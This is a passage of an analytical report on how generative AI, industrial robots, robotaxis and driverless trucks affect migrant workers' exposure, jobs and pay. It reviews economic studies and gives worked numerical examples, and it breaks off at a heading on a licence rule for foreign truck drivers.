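Suppose there are only three occupations, and their scores for exposure to generative AI, which produces text and images, are 0.04 for dishwashers, 0.10 for drivers and 0.60 for office clerks. The dishwashers' score is close to the real one. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives them 0.041, which puts them among the ten least exposed occupations. The other scores and the employment shares below are invented. Among migrants, 40% are dishwashers, 40% are drivers and 20% are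 clerks. Among native-born workers, the shares are 10%, 20% and 70%.

Suppose 40% of migrants work in a job where a technology could do 4% of the tasks, 40% are drivers, for whom it could do 10%, and 20% work in a job where it could do 60%. Migrants' average exposure is then 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60, or about 0.18. If 10%, 20% and 70% of native-born workers hold those same jobs, their exposure is 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.60, or about 0.44. But if the technology is a self-driving car that could do 80% of a driver's tasks and none of the others' tasks, exposure is 0.32 for migrants and 0.16 for native-born workers. With everyone in the same jobs, migrants' exposure goes from less than half that of native-born workers to twice as much.

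The formula also assumes that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks. If migrant clerks mostly enter data while native-born clerks meet clients, the formula will understate the difference between the two groups.

### Why exposure studies disagree

In the United States, immigrant-origin workers and other workers appear about equally likely to hold jobs at risk of decline. The Migration Policy Institute's *Navigating the Future of Work* sorted 2018 jobs by whether automation, offshoring and other trends were likely to make them grow or decline. It found 26% of immigrant-origin workers in declining jobs, compared with 29% of other workers. For growing "jobs of the future", the shares were 22% and 24%. However, "immigrant-origin" includes the US-born children of immigrants, who grew up with the language and local schooling. Including them may mask a higher risk among recent arrivals. Latinos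 were also more likely than other large ethnic groups to have declining jobs, whether or not their parents were immigrants.

*Digital transformation* (2018) summarises research on the EU by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the University of Salamanca, which found much worse results for migrants. After allowing for education, migrants had between 2.3 and 3 times the odds of working in a job with high automation potential, compared with EU citizens working in their home country. (Three times the odds is less than three times the chance. If 20 in 100 home-country workers had such jobs, tripling the odds would give about 43 in 100 migrants, or roughly twice the chance.) Even among graduates, those who had moved to another EU country, or to the EU from outside, had three times the odds of those who had stayed at home.

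The European researchers used only nine job categories and treated elementary occupations, such as cleaning and food preparation, as the most at risk. Nearly half of workers from outside the EU were in either elementary jobs or sales and service. The ranking reflects what people expected of automation before generative AI. A ranking of jobs by risk from chatbots would put kitchen helpers near the bottom instead of near the top.

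The World Bank's *Migration, Automation, and the Malaysian Labor Market* (2024) found that migrants in Malaysia were more likely than Malaysians to do automatable tasks, even when their qualifications were similar. The report also predicts that automation will substantially affect Malaysians, because they make up much more of the workforce. Migrants can therefore face a higher risk per person and still account for a minority of the jobs lost.

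These results can all be true, because the countries admit different people for different work and the researchers measured different threats. Together with the estimates for AI, they show that migrants in general are not always more exposed than everyone else.

### Newer estimates for AI

Magda and Krząkała (2025), in *New and changing risks of labour market attachment*, used a 2022 survey of about 350,000 workers across the EU. They divided occupations at the middle of each country's range of AI exposure, and workers by whether they used digital devices at work a lot or little, if at all. Migrants were about 9 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar native-born workers to be in a highly exposed occupation, and 10 points more likely to have a job with low exposure and little or no use of digital devices, such as cleaning, farm labour or building work.

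Magda and Krząkała expect AI to cause little disruption in jobs done without computers, but point out that people in these jobs will find it harder to move into jobs that require computer use. For a migrant who hopes to go from cleaning to office work, AI could make office jobs scarcer even if it has little effect on cleaning jobs.

Migrants' exposure to AI also appears low in the US. Pew Research Center found that 31% of foreign-born workers were in the jobs least exposed to AI and 15% were in the most exposed. Pew suggests this may be because many work in construction, maintenance and production. In Britain, *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) ranked workers by their jobs' exposure to generative AI, with higher percentiles meaning more exposure. Higher managers and professionals averaged the 69th percentile, while machine operatives, customer service staff and people in elementary jobs averaged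 the 14th. This roughly reverses the order in earlier waves of automation, which mostly affected routine manual and clerical work. The British ranking doesn't separate migrants from native-born workers, but by the formula above, a group concentrated in manual jobs would have low exposure.

Canada is an exception. Statistics Canada's *Experimental Estimates of Potential Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure in Canada* (2024) used a score that combines 52 human abilities, such as understanding speech, with ten applications of AI, such as translation. Each ability has a rating for how closely it relates to what AI can do. An occupation's score is the average of these ratings, weighted by how much the occupation uses each ability and how important the ability is to the work. The score therefore measures overlap between AI and human abilities instead of counting tasks, and can only rank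 occupations against each other.

A further adjustment lowers the score for jobs where AI is more likely to assist people than replace them. For example, AI has many of the abilities a judge uses, but society may insist that a human make the decision. The most worrying jobs are those with high exposure where AI is unlikely to complement the worker.

Between May 2016 and May 2021, the share of recent immigrants in such jobs rose from 29% to 37%, while the share of Canadian-born employees was 29% in both months. The main known reason is that nearly a tenth of the newer arrivals worked as computer and information systems professionals, about twice the earlier proportion. The pandemic may also have contributed, because it temporarily reduced employment in some less exposed jobs. Canada selects many immigrants for their education, and the work these people do overlaps most with what AI does, so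 their high exposure is a poor guide to the exposure of newcomers who start in warehouses.

The Canadian data can also be used to compare the four entry jobs, or at least the broad groups that contain them:

| Job | Exposed, AI unlikely to complement workers | Exposed, AI likely to complement workers | Low exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving and warehouse handling | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Call-centre work | 77% | 2% | 21% |
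| Translation and interpreting | 46% | 33% | 21% |

The index covers software that works with language, images and other data, but not AI combined with robots, so the first row rates taxi drivers as safe even though robotaxis now carry passengers. Whether migrants have "low AI exposure" therefore depends partly on whether the measure includes vehicles and robots. The third row is also weak evidence, because the Canadian group that contains translators is as mixed as the American one.

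The Canadian study warns that highly educated workers who lose exposed jobs may move down into less exposed ones and push out workers with less education. Exposure scores can't capture this because they describe each job separately.

### How economists isolate the effect of robots

Economists studying the effects of automation have mostly looked at industrial robots, which have been in use long enough to provide data. They can't simply compare regions with many robots to regions with few. In a booming region, employers may buy robots at the same time as migrants arrive for work, which would make it seem that robots create jobs for migrants. Elsewhere, employers may buy robots because they can't find workers.

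The usual answer is a shift-share design. Researchers predict how many robots a region received from the industries it had beforehand and from the growth of robots in each industry nationwide:

*Predicted exposure of a region = the sum, over all industries, of (industry's share of the region's jobs at the start × national increase in robots per worker in the industry)*

If carmakers nationwide added 20 robots per thousand workers, food factories added 2, and other industries added none, the predicted increase for a region with 20% of its jobs in carmaking and 10% in food production would be 0.20 × 20 + 0.10 × 2 = 4.2 robots per thousand workers. For a region with 2% in carmaking and 10% in food production, it would be 0.6. The "share" is the local industry mix, and the "shift" is the national trend. Because researchers fix the mix before the robots arrive, a later local boom can't affect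 the prediction.

A national trend in robot use can still reflect national conditions. German carmakers might add robots because their cars are selling well, and strong sales would also raise wages. Many studies therefore use the growth in robot use in the same industries abroad to isolate the part of the trend that comes from better or cheaper technology.

The design still assumes that, without robots, carmaking regions would have developed like similar regions with other industries. If car factories were also losing orders to foreign competitors, for instance, researchers could mistake job losses from trade for an effect of robots. They try to adjust for such trends, but can do so only for those they know about and can measure.

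### What robots did to jobs and wages

In the best-known American study, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, as *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* reports. In these data, displacement outweighed productivity gains. The estimate combines migrants and native-born workers, so it can't show whether migrants lost more.

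In *Robots, Natives and Immigrants in US local labor markets*, Javed (2023) found that between 1990 and 2014, one more robot per thousand workers cut the employment rate by 0.38 percentage points for native-born people and 0.67 points for immigrants. Javed attributes the difference to specialisation, since immigrants did more of the work that robots could take over.

For example, in an area with 80,000 native-born and 20,000 immigrant adults, one more robot per thousand workers would leave about 300 fewer native-born people and 134 fewer immigrants in work. Most of the people left without work as a result would be native-born, but each immigrant would face a higher risk.

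In *From Immigrants to Robots*, Borjas and Freeman (2019) asked whether a new robot or a new immigrant has more effect on the workers already in an industry. They used 19.5 million records of individual US workers from 2004 to 2016. To separate causation from correlation, they predicted US robot purchases from purchases in Japan and Germany, and immigration from where people of each nationality had lived and worked in 1970.

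Borjas and Freeman model both robots and immigrants as extra labour. If one robot does the work of three people, ten robots add as much competition as thirty new workers, and wages fall until employers want to use all the labour available. They estimated that a robot reduced jobs and pay in its industry by about as much as two to three extra workers, and by as much as three to four for some groups. An extra immigrant had a much smaller effect. The losses fell mainly on people with little education and on those in occupations that experts considered automatable.

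The comparison doesn't show whether robots hurt migrants more than other workers, but many new migrants start among the less-educated workers who lost most. Robots were still too few to explain much of the overall change in wages. The model leaves out any extra demand that immigrants or cheaper goods create. It also treats each industry in each state as a separate market, so it misses the effect on warehouse wages when a displaced factory worker takes a warehouse job.

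### Conflicting results from Europe

Giesing studied 403 German counties between 2005 and 2018, using social security records for a 2% sample of workers, jobseekers and benefit recipients. She predicted the number of robots in each county from its mix of 28 industries in 2004, and used data on robots in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to isolate the effect of technology. She also adjusted for trade and software spending.

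Robots lowered migrants' wages at all three levels of education, compared with what they would otherwise have been. Migrants' pay did not necessarily fall, because their average daily pay rose by about 8% over the period, compared with 12% for others. Native-born workers' wages did not fall significantly at any level of education, and rose for those with vocational training. Giesing found that robots had no significant effect on unemployment or on the number of new migrants arriving. In manufacturing, however, robots reduced the number of migrants in work relative to native-born workers.

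She suggests that native-born workers benefited from higher productivity while migrants competed with the machines. This fits the warehouse example above, but the records can't confirm it because they list workers' sectors and earnings, not which tasks robots took over.

A 2024 study of robots, patents and digital equipment in the EU, Ghodsi, Stehrer and Barišić's *Which Migrant Jobs are Linked with the Adoption of Novel Technologies*, found nearly the opposite. FIW's *Technological Advancements and Migrant Employment*, written by two of the three researchers, reports that robots displaced native-born workers more than migrants, so the migrant share of employment rose. New patents were associated with more jobs for migrants, and the results for digital equipment were mixed.

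The task model is one explanation for the conflict. Most industrial robots work in factories, while many migrants in the EU work in sales, services and elementary jobs such as cleaning. If native-born workers hold most of the factory jobs in a country, they will lose most of the jobs that robots take. In Javed's study, immigrants in the United States did more of the automatable work than native-born workers, so they lost more. The model can't fully explain why Giesing found harm to migrants in Germany, which is a large part of the EU. Differences in methods and outcome measures probably matter as well.

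People can also leave an area after local employers adopt robots. Chopra and Mukherji (2024) found in *Automation and Local Labour Markets* that low-skilled immigrants in the US do so more readily than native-born workers. These departures can make the local employment rate look better than it would if everyone had stayed.

These studies provide little direct evidence about the four entry jobs. In 2016, manufacturing firms bought about 90% of new industrial robots in the US, and carmakers alone bought about half, according to Borjas and Freeman. A robot that welds car doors, for example, doesn't compete with a taxi driver. But the studies show that the same technology can affect migrants and native-born workers differently, and that the direction of the difference depends on where each group works.

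### AI in German counties before ChatGPT

Giesing also wrote the only one of these studies that measures how AI affects migrants' pay and unemployment. She searched about 58 million German online vacancies from 2014 to 2020 for AI skills, using terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "machine translation". Her measure is the share of AI skills among all skills employers asked for, which was only about 0.1% in 2020. She again applied the local industry mix and used Swiss vacancies in the same industries to isolate the effect of AI.

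This measure shows where companies wanted people who could build or run AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It can't show what happened to translators or call-centre agents whose employers bought a chatbot. The AI of 2014 to 2020 could also do far less than today's.

In counties with more demand for AI skills, the pay gap between migrants and native-born workers was wider at every level of education. Giesing writes that AI lowered migrants' wages and raised those of native-born workers. Her economy-wide estimates, however, add up to a wage increase for both groups, though a smaller one for migrants. Among people without vocational training, an AI share 0.01 percentage points higher was associated with daily wages about €8.50 higher for native-born workers and €2.30 higher for migrants.

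These effects are very large for such a small change in the wording of vacancies. This analysis compares yearly levels of pay, whereas the robot analysis follows changes over 13 years. A county around Munich has more AI vacancies than a rural one, but it also has better-paying companies and higher rents. The adjustments may not remove all such differences, so part of the wider pay gap may be due to a city's wealth rather than AI.

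The unemployment results also require caution. Within each education level, AI was associated with higher unemployment among migrants and lower unemployment among native-born workers. When Giesing combined all levels, the difference between the two groups was no longer detectable.

She then separated the sectors most exposed to AI, including information technology, professional services and public administration, from the rest of the economy. Migrants' wages fell and their unemployment rose in the least exposed sectors, where new migrants were also arriving in larger numbers. Migrants in the most exposed sectors did not lose out.

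Giesing suggests that migrants already in Germany moved into the AI-heavy sectors and that employers filled their old jobs with newcomers, perhaps at lower pay. If so, average pay among migrants in the less exposed sectors could fall without anyone taking a pay cut, because more of them would be new arrivals. The newcomers might even have gained, since AI would have opened up entry jobs for them. Alternatively, displaced workers may have crowded into these sectors and driven wages down, which would have hurt newcomers. The published results can't show which of these happened.

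Her definition of a migrant is also a problem because it includes anyone without German citizenship, even people born in Germany, and excludes migrants who have naturalised. Migrants who become citizens have often done well, and their wages are then counted with those of native-born workers. Some of the gap may therefore exist because these people are no longer counted as migrants. The data also leave out self-employed workers, including many taxi owners and freelance translators.

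### When migrant workers become scarce or plentiful

The number of migrants can also affect how much companies automate. A robot that saves the wages of three packers is a better investment if packers are expensive or hard to find. If many newcomers are willing to pack for lower pay, a company may decide not to buy the robot.

Mann and Pozzoli tested this using data from 1995 to 2019 on about 3,000 Danish firms, nearly all with more than 50 employees. They inferred which firms had adopted robots from import records, since Denmark imports most of its robots. Over this period, the non-Western share of workers rose from about 1.5% to almost 8%.

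Migrants may choose places with plenty of jobs, so Mann and Pozzoli needed to separate the effect of migration from that of local prosperity. Denmark placed refugees almost randomly from 1986 to 1998, and later arrivals often settled near people from the same country. The economists could therefore use a shift-share design with nationalities in place of industries. They predicted how many migrants each municipality would receive based on the nationalities living there in 1993 and the later growth of each nationality.

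A one-percentage-point increase in a municipality's share of non-Western migrants made firms there 7% less likely to adopt robots. This is probably because a larger migrant share also lowered wages for low-skilled work. Danish collective agreements limit how far such wages can fall, so Mann and Pozzoli expect a stronger effect in countries with fewer limits. The 2024 journal version, *Robots and Immigration*, confirms that firms adopted fewer robots and concludes that migrants' age and low skill level made them especially easy to substitute for robots.

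This finding suggests that migrants can influence the pace of automation, because their willingness to work for low pay can delay the adoption of machines that would replace them. It also means that higher pay or better protection in entry jobs, though welcome to workers, could make automation more attractive to employers.

The end of the Bracero programme is an example of the opposite case, in which a government removes migrant workers. From 1942 to 1964, the programme let Mexican men work on US farms under temporary contracts, and in the late 1950s it brought in more than 400,000 a year. The US government ended it partly to improve pay and job prospects for American farm workers.

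Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had relied heavily on these workers with states that had used few or none. Farm wages did not rise faster in the states that lost the most workers. Growers there adopted machines where they could. California tomato growers switched to mechanical harvesters within a few years. Farmers reduced production of crops that no machine could yet pick well, such as asparagus and strawberries.

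Growers could respond quickly because the tomato harvester already existed when the programme ended. The episode involved a single industry and a sudden ban, so it can't show how a taxi company or a call centre would react. It does suggest that fewer migrants need not mean more jobs for native-born workers, even in work that migrants used to do.

The United States may now be going through a similar change on a much larger scale. Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Crackdown Fails to Deliver Jobs for US-Born Workers* (2026) reports that more people may have left the country than moved there in 2025, which would be the first time in at least half a century. The Brookings Institution, a research institute, estimates a net loss of between 10,000 and 295,000 people (Fortune, 2026).

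The fall in the number of migrant *workers* is harder to establish. The National Foundation for American Policy's *Labor Force Analysis* (2026) put the fall at just over 100,000 in February 2026, but found over 1.4 million fewer workers than official projections had implied. The underlying household survey is very volatile. It showed immigrant employment rising by 600,000 between December 2025 and January 2026, and in March Fortune reported that the foundation had found a fall of 596,000 foreign-born workers since January. Departures and arrivals are unlikely to explain such large, rapid swings.

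Unemployment among native-born workers rose during the same period, while some businesses found it harder to fill vacancies. Economists told Bloomberg Law that employers can't easily replace immigrants in many labour-intensive jobs. This pattern resembles the Bracero result for native-born workers, but the economy was also slowing, so the fall in immigration may not have caused the rise in unemployment.

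There is no good evidence yet on whether these employers are buying more machines. Ordering and installing machines takes time, and the Danish result came from 25 years of data. Employers who are short of workers can also automate quickly only if a machine that does the job is already on sale, as was true for tomatoes in 1964 but not for strawberries.

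## Driving: taxis, ride-hailing and trucks

Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas, where they compete with taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage. For now, a licensing rule threatens far more migrant truck drivers in the United States than automation does.

### How far robotaxis have spread

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest American operator of driverless taxis. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with a public service at the start of September 2026, after Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. By 20 October it had 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. These figures exclude other operators, such as Tesla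 in the US and Baidu in China.

Waymo doesn't publish the size of each local fleet. Bloomberg has estimated them, and Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, lists the results. These are the six largest as of September 2026, with the density worked out from the other two columns:

| Metropolitan area | Cars | Service area (km²) | Cars per km² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 | about 1.4 |
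| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 | about 2.9 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 | about 0.6 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 | about 0.8 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 | about 0.8 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 | about 0.8 |

About half of Waymo's fleet is therefore in two Californian cities. The best ride counts also come from California, where companies must report to the state regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, 50% more than a year earlier. With at least 2,100 cars in the state, the average car gave at most about 24 rides a day, which is probably more than most human drivers give in a shift.

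Robotaxis still provide a small share of the country's rides. In 2025, *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, an article on The Rideshare Guy, a website for app drivers, reported that human drivers provided the "overwhelming majority" of trips nationwide. The fleet has grown since, but New York City alone has about 40 licensed drivers for every Waymo car in the country. New York was not among the 14 cities in September, so its drivers, more than nine in ten of whom were born abroad, had not yet faced this competition.

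That could change quickly. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), citing the news site Semafor, reports that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Herger's list of countries where Waymo plans to operate includes Canada, Japan, Britain, France and Germany, but not Norway or Sweden, where much of the research on migrant taxi drivers comes from. The German plan was at the mapping stage in August, and *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (AFP, 2026) says tests would begin with specialist drivers at the wheel.

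More cars do not necessarily provide more rides. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's mileage in California rose by 18% while its rides fell by 3%, and its cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons. The fleet may have outgrown demand, or cars may have been preparing for service in new areas. Waymo had also stopped using freeways for more than two months, until late July, and may have distributed its cars inefficiently as they returned to freeways. If demand is the problem, a fleet five times as large would take fewer than five times as many rides from human drivers.

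### How a robotaxi fleet affects a driver's income

Drivers who work through apps such as Uber are paid for rides but not for the time they spend waiting between them. When some passengers choose robotaxis, drivers get fewer requests, so they wait longer and make fewer trips per hour. The company also has less need to pay bonuses to get enough drivers onto the road. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber itself offers robotaxis, because passengers book Waymo's cars through its app.

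The number of rides human drivers lose to robotaxis depends on what the robotaxi passengers would otherwise have done. In a hypothetical city, 5,000 drivers each give 20 rides a day, or 100,000 in total. Robotaxis then begin carrying 10,000 passengers a day, of whom 4,000 would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. The other 6,000 would have used human drivers, who therefore lose 6,000 rides a day. If all the drivers keep working, each gives an average of 18.8 rides a day, 6% fewer than before.

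If 300 drivers quit, however, the remaining 4,700 again give 20 rides each. Average earnings return to their earlier level, although 300 people have lost their income. The average also leaves out newcomers who would have started driving that year but did not. Data on the pay of working drivers can therefore miss part of the harm, particularly the harm to people who would have used driving to enter the labour market.

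Lower prices could attract many new passengers to robotaxis, including some people who never take taxis now. The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* cites projections that robotaxis will need to charge around $1 a mile to be profitable at scale, compared with about $3.25 for a human driver. But at that price, many existing passengers would also switch to robotaxis, and human drivers might have to accept lower fares to keep the rest.

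A small drop in fares can cause a much larger percentage drop in a driver's income, because the car costs the same whether or not it has passengers. Suppose a newcomer collects $6,000 a month in fares, pays $3,000 to rent the car (the amount one New York driver reported) and spends $600 on fuel, leaving $2,400. If fares fall by 5%, or $300, and costs stay the same, the driver's income falls by 12.5%. Someone who owns the car outright loses a smaller share. Newcomers without savings are more likely to rent, so a robotaxi fleet could hurt them more than it hurts established drivers working the same streets.

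Migrant drivers can respond to competition from robotaxis by driving longer hours, which protects their income but leaves less time for language classes. They can also move to a part of the city that robotaxis don't serve, switch to delivering food, or leave the trade.

### What has happened to app drivers' pay

The most detailed public figures come from Gridwise, a company that analyses data from app drivers. As The Rideshare Guy reports, it compared July 2024 with July 2025 in four cities with robotaxis and in the country as a whole:

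| | Hourly pay | Gap to national trend | Bonuses per trip | Share of time with passengers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −7.9 points | about −47% | −3.1% |
| Austin | −5.3% | −6.3 points | about −33% | +1.3% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −5.7 points | over −64% | −8.6% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −4.8 points | over −64% | +1.4% |
| United States | +1.0% | | −47.1% | −2.9% |

The gap column shows the local change minus the national change. If pay in San Francisco had followed the national trend, a driver who earned $25 an hour in 2024 would have earned $25.25 in 2025. At the local rate, that driver would have earned about $23.28, nearly $2 less.

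The other columns don't fully support attributing that $2 to robotaxis. If robotaxis were taking passengers away, drivers should have spent more time waiting. In Austin and Phoenix they spent slightly less time waiting than a year earlier, even though their hourly pay fell. Austin's drivers also kept more of their bonuses than drivers nationally. The city had only about 100 Waymo cars at the time, which seems too few to cut pay across the metropolitan area by 6%. San Francisco had the largest fall in pay, but its change in waiting time was close to the national one.

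Los Angeles fits the expected pattern best, because waiting time rose sharply there and bonuses fell more than nationally. But the city also had large protests in the summer of 2025. According to an analysis that Hubbard cites, the protests reduced Waymo's ridership until September. They may have reduced Uber's ridership as well.

Factors other than Waymo can also make a city differ from the national trend. More people may have started driving in these cities, which would reduce trips per driver even without robotaxis. Tourism may have changed. Waymo also chose its cities, probably for their weather, wealth and demand for taxis, and such places might have departed from the national trend anyway. Four cities are too few to average out these differences. A more convincing study would compare drivers on either side of the boundary of Waymo's service area, in the same city and month, before and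 after the service opened.

Gridwise's 2026 report adds data up to the end of 2025. In the last quarter of that year, trips per hour were 5.3% lower than a year earlier in cities with robotaxis and 2.6% lower nationally. In Los Angeles they fell by nearly 10%. Hourly pay before expenses rose by about 1.8% nationally but fell by 3.7% in Los Angeles, 1.7% in San Francisco and 0.4% in Phoenix, so the gaps to the national trend were 5.5, 3.5 and 2.2 points. (These can't be added to the earlier gaps, because the two twelve-month periods overlap.)

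In both San Francisco and Phoenix, the gap was less than half as large as in the earlier report. That is hard to explain if robotaxis alone caused the earlier falls, unless some drivers had left and the rest were sharing the work, as in the invented city above.

Drivers in Los Angeles made 10% fewer trips per hour but earned only 3.7% less, which implies that they earned about 7% more per trip. The same calculation gives a rise of about 4.5% nationally. Fares may have gone up faster in Los Angeles, or robotaxis may have taken many of the short, cheap rides and left drivers with longer ones. Waymo's rides in California averaged about four miles in 2026, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it. Los Angeles also has the densest fleet in the table of cities, at about three cars per square kilometre, although that figure is from almost a year after Gridwise's data.

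Some drivers report much larger losses. Experienced drivers in Austin told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had dropped after Waymo arrived, some by 30% to 40%. The website spoke to only a few drivers, and those who lost the most may have been the most willing to talk. But their accounts and Gridwise's average could both be accurate. Drivers' fixed costs don't fall when fares do, so their take-home earnings fall by a larger percentage. Drivers who work mainly downtown, where the robotaxis are, can also lose far more than the citywide average.

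None of these figures separate migrant from native-born drivers, so they don't show whether a migrant driver loses more than a native-born one. Migrants probably bear much of any total loss, because they make up a large share of drivers.

### What happened to taxi drivers when Uber arrived

The closest well-measured precedent is Uber. In *Driving the Gig Economy* (2024), Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues used US tax records from 2010 to 2016 to follow nearly everyone who reported income as a self-employed taxi or limousine driver. The records also include place of birth. Uber reached metropolitan areas in different years (two in 2011 and 51 in 2014, for example), so they could compare drivers in cities where it had arrived with drivers in cities where it had not. They adjusted for differences between cities, local job growth and drivers' characteristics.

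The study followed people who were already driving in both 2009 and 2010, before the apps spread, and divided them by whether they earned more or less than $12,000 a year from driving. In cities that didn't cap the number of taxis, the lower-earning drivers were 6.6 percentage points more likely to leave the trade in a given year once Uber had been there for four years, while higher-earning drivers were no more likely to leave than before.

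Four years after Uber's arrival, lower earners who stayed made about $600 a year less from driving than they would have otherwise, and higher earners who stayed made about $1,200 less, or nearly 7% of their 2010 earnings. Drivers who stayed also seem to have driven about 80 more miles a week, though this is a rough estimate that the economists worked out from the expenses drivers claimed. The extra mileage suggests that some drivers made up for lower earnings per ride by working longer.

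Drivers who left the taxi trade generally did not move into other work. Uber's effect on leaving employment altogether was only somewhat smaller than its effect on leaving taxi driving, and few of the drivers took a job with an employer. Some may have retired, moved abroad or worked informally, which tax records can't distinguish from unemployment. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that displaced drivers easily find other work.

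Losses were smaller in cities with a cap on taxis. Lower earners there lost nothing, and higher earners lost about a third as much as in cities without caps, possibly because capped cities had too few taxis and the apps mostly served passengers who previously couldn't get one. In New York, where Uber drivers had to take the course and exam described earlier, existing drivers earned slightly more after Uber came. Local rules and unmet demand can therefore affect whether a new competitor reduces drivers' income, and the same may be true of robotaxis.

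Uber also changed who became a driver. Between 2013 and 2016, the share of new drivers born in the United States rose from 31% to 58%, the share who also had a job with an employer rose from 52% to 75%, and the share who were women rose from 15% to 25%. The app let people drive for a few hours after work without renting a taxi or knowing anyone in the trade, so the advantages that ethnic networks had given newcomers, such as a cousin with a permit, mattered less.

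The number of migrants who started driving almost certainly rose between 2013 and 2016, even though the share of new drivers born abroad fell from 69% to 42%, because the total number of self-employed drivers more than tripled. But new drivers' average first-year earnings from driving, after expenses, fell from $7,190 for those who started in 2011 to $2,110 for those who started in 2016, partly because so many of the later group drove only part-time.

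Most of the drivers exposed to losses from the new competition were migrants, although the study doesn't report losses by birthplace. Abraham and colleagues found that drivers already in the trade in 2011 were less often native-born than the new drivers of any later year, so more than two thirds of them must have been born abroad. A growing share of the new drivers were native-born people who also earned a wage elsewhere.

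The Oslo taxi-app drivers whom Oppegaard studied had very few other job options in Norway. An app can therefore attract people with other jobs in one country and people with no alternative in another. Wages elsewhere, licensing rules and access to welfare benefits could all affect which happens.

Taxi drivers who lost passengers to Uber could drive for Uber, and newcomers could start there, but when a passenger switches from Uber to a robotaxi, no other driver gets the fare. Uber also became a fallback for people who had lost other jobs. One year after Uber arrived in a city, losing a job in a mass layoff raised a person's chance of starting to drive by 23% of the average rate of entry. Four years after its arrival, the increase was 79% of that rate. If AI displaces office workers while robotaxis reduce the demand for drivers, those workers and newly arrived migrants would compete for fewer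 rides.

### The jobs that robotaxis create

A driverless car still needs people to clean it, charge it, repair it and help it when it gets stuck. Remote staff can advise a car that has stopped in front of a confusing roadblock. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote team helped cars at 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 stops for every 100 rides, or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles. The rate per mile didn't change from the previous quarter, so a company whose cars drive more needs more remote help, even if the cars are carrying no passengers.

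A rough calculation compares the number of these jobs with the number of driving jobs. If each stop takes five minutes of staff time, the stops add up to about 13,500 hours in the quarter, or 26 full-time workers. The true number must be higher, since staff also have to be on duty when no car needs help. If each of the 2,100 or so cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles needs an hour of cleaning, charging and checking a day, that work takes another 370 workers. At two rides an hour, the same 4.08 million rides would have required about 3,900 full-time human drivers.

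On these assumptions, robotaxis create about one job for every ten that drivers would have had. If cars and stops need twice as much staff time, they create one for every five. The staff times are invented, and only the rides, stops and approximate number of cars come from records. The comparison overstates the driving jobs lost, because some passengers wouldn't have taken a taxi with a driver. But the new jobs would come close to replacing the old ones only under very different assumptions.

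Some of the new jobs could suit newcomers. Cleaning a car or plugging it in, like warehouse work, requires little of the local language. Workers also have a supervisor who can later give them a reference, which self-employed drivers don't. Their pay might be steadier too, because they don't rent the car or wait unpaid for passengers.

Remote support jobs require more language skill, because workers have to speak fluently with worried passengers or the police. Companies can also locate these jobs anywhere with a good connection, including another country. Repairing sensors takes technical training. Drivers who chose the trade because it had no boss and flexible hours may not want a night shift in a depot, and a depot manager, unlike the licensing office, can reject applicants because of an accent or a missing reference. Robotaxis would thus replace work that people can largely start on their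 own with a smaller number of jobs that depend on an employer hiring them.

A company preparing to launch in a new city also creates temporary work for specialist drivers, who sit at the wheel during mapping and testing. Most of these jobs disappear once the service becomes driverless.

### Driverless trucks

Truck automation has progressed slowly, even though motorways look easier to automate than city streets. On a motorway, a truck follows a known route with no pedestrians. According to Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, many companies failed in the early 2020s and the industry is only now showing "signs of life".

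Aurora, one of the leading American developers of driverless trucks, had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026. A long-haul driver may cover around 100,000 miles a year, so this is about what four or five drivers cover in a year. Aurora has agreed to supply 500 trucks to the freight company Hirschbach. Aurora's manufacturing partner, Roush, aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

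FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Volvo and its partners had also launched a service in Texas. In August, Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). The Teamsters union had sued days earlier to overturn the state's rules.

A driverless truck can run for most of the day, while a human driver has to rest. If each truck did the work of three drivers, a year's production of 1,000 trucks could replace 3,000 driving jobs. That is a small number in an occupation where roughly 200,000 foreign nationals without permanent residence held licences, in addition to all other drivers. People are also likely to keep doing local deliveries, loading and city driving for longer than motorway driving. Automation is therefore unlikely to explain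 why migrants might be leaving American trucking in 2026.

### The licence rule for foreign truck drivers

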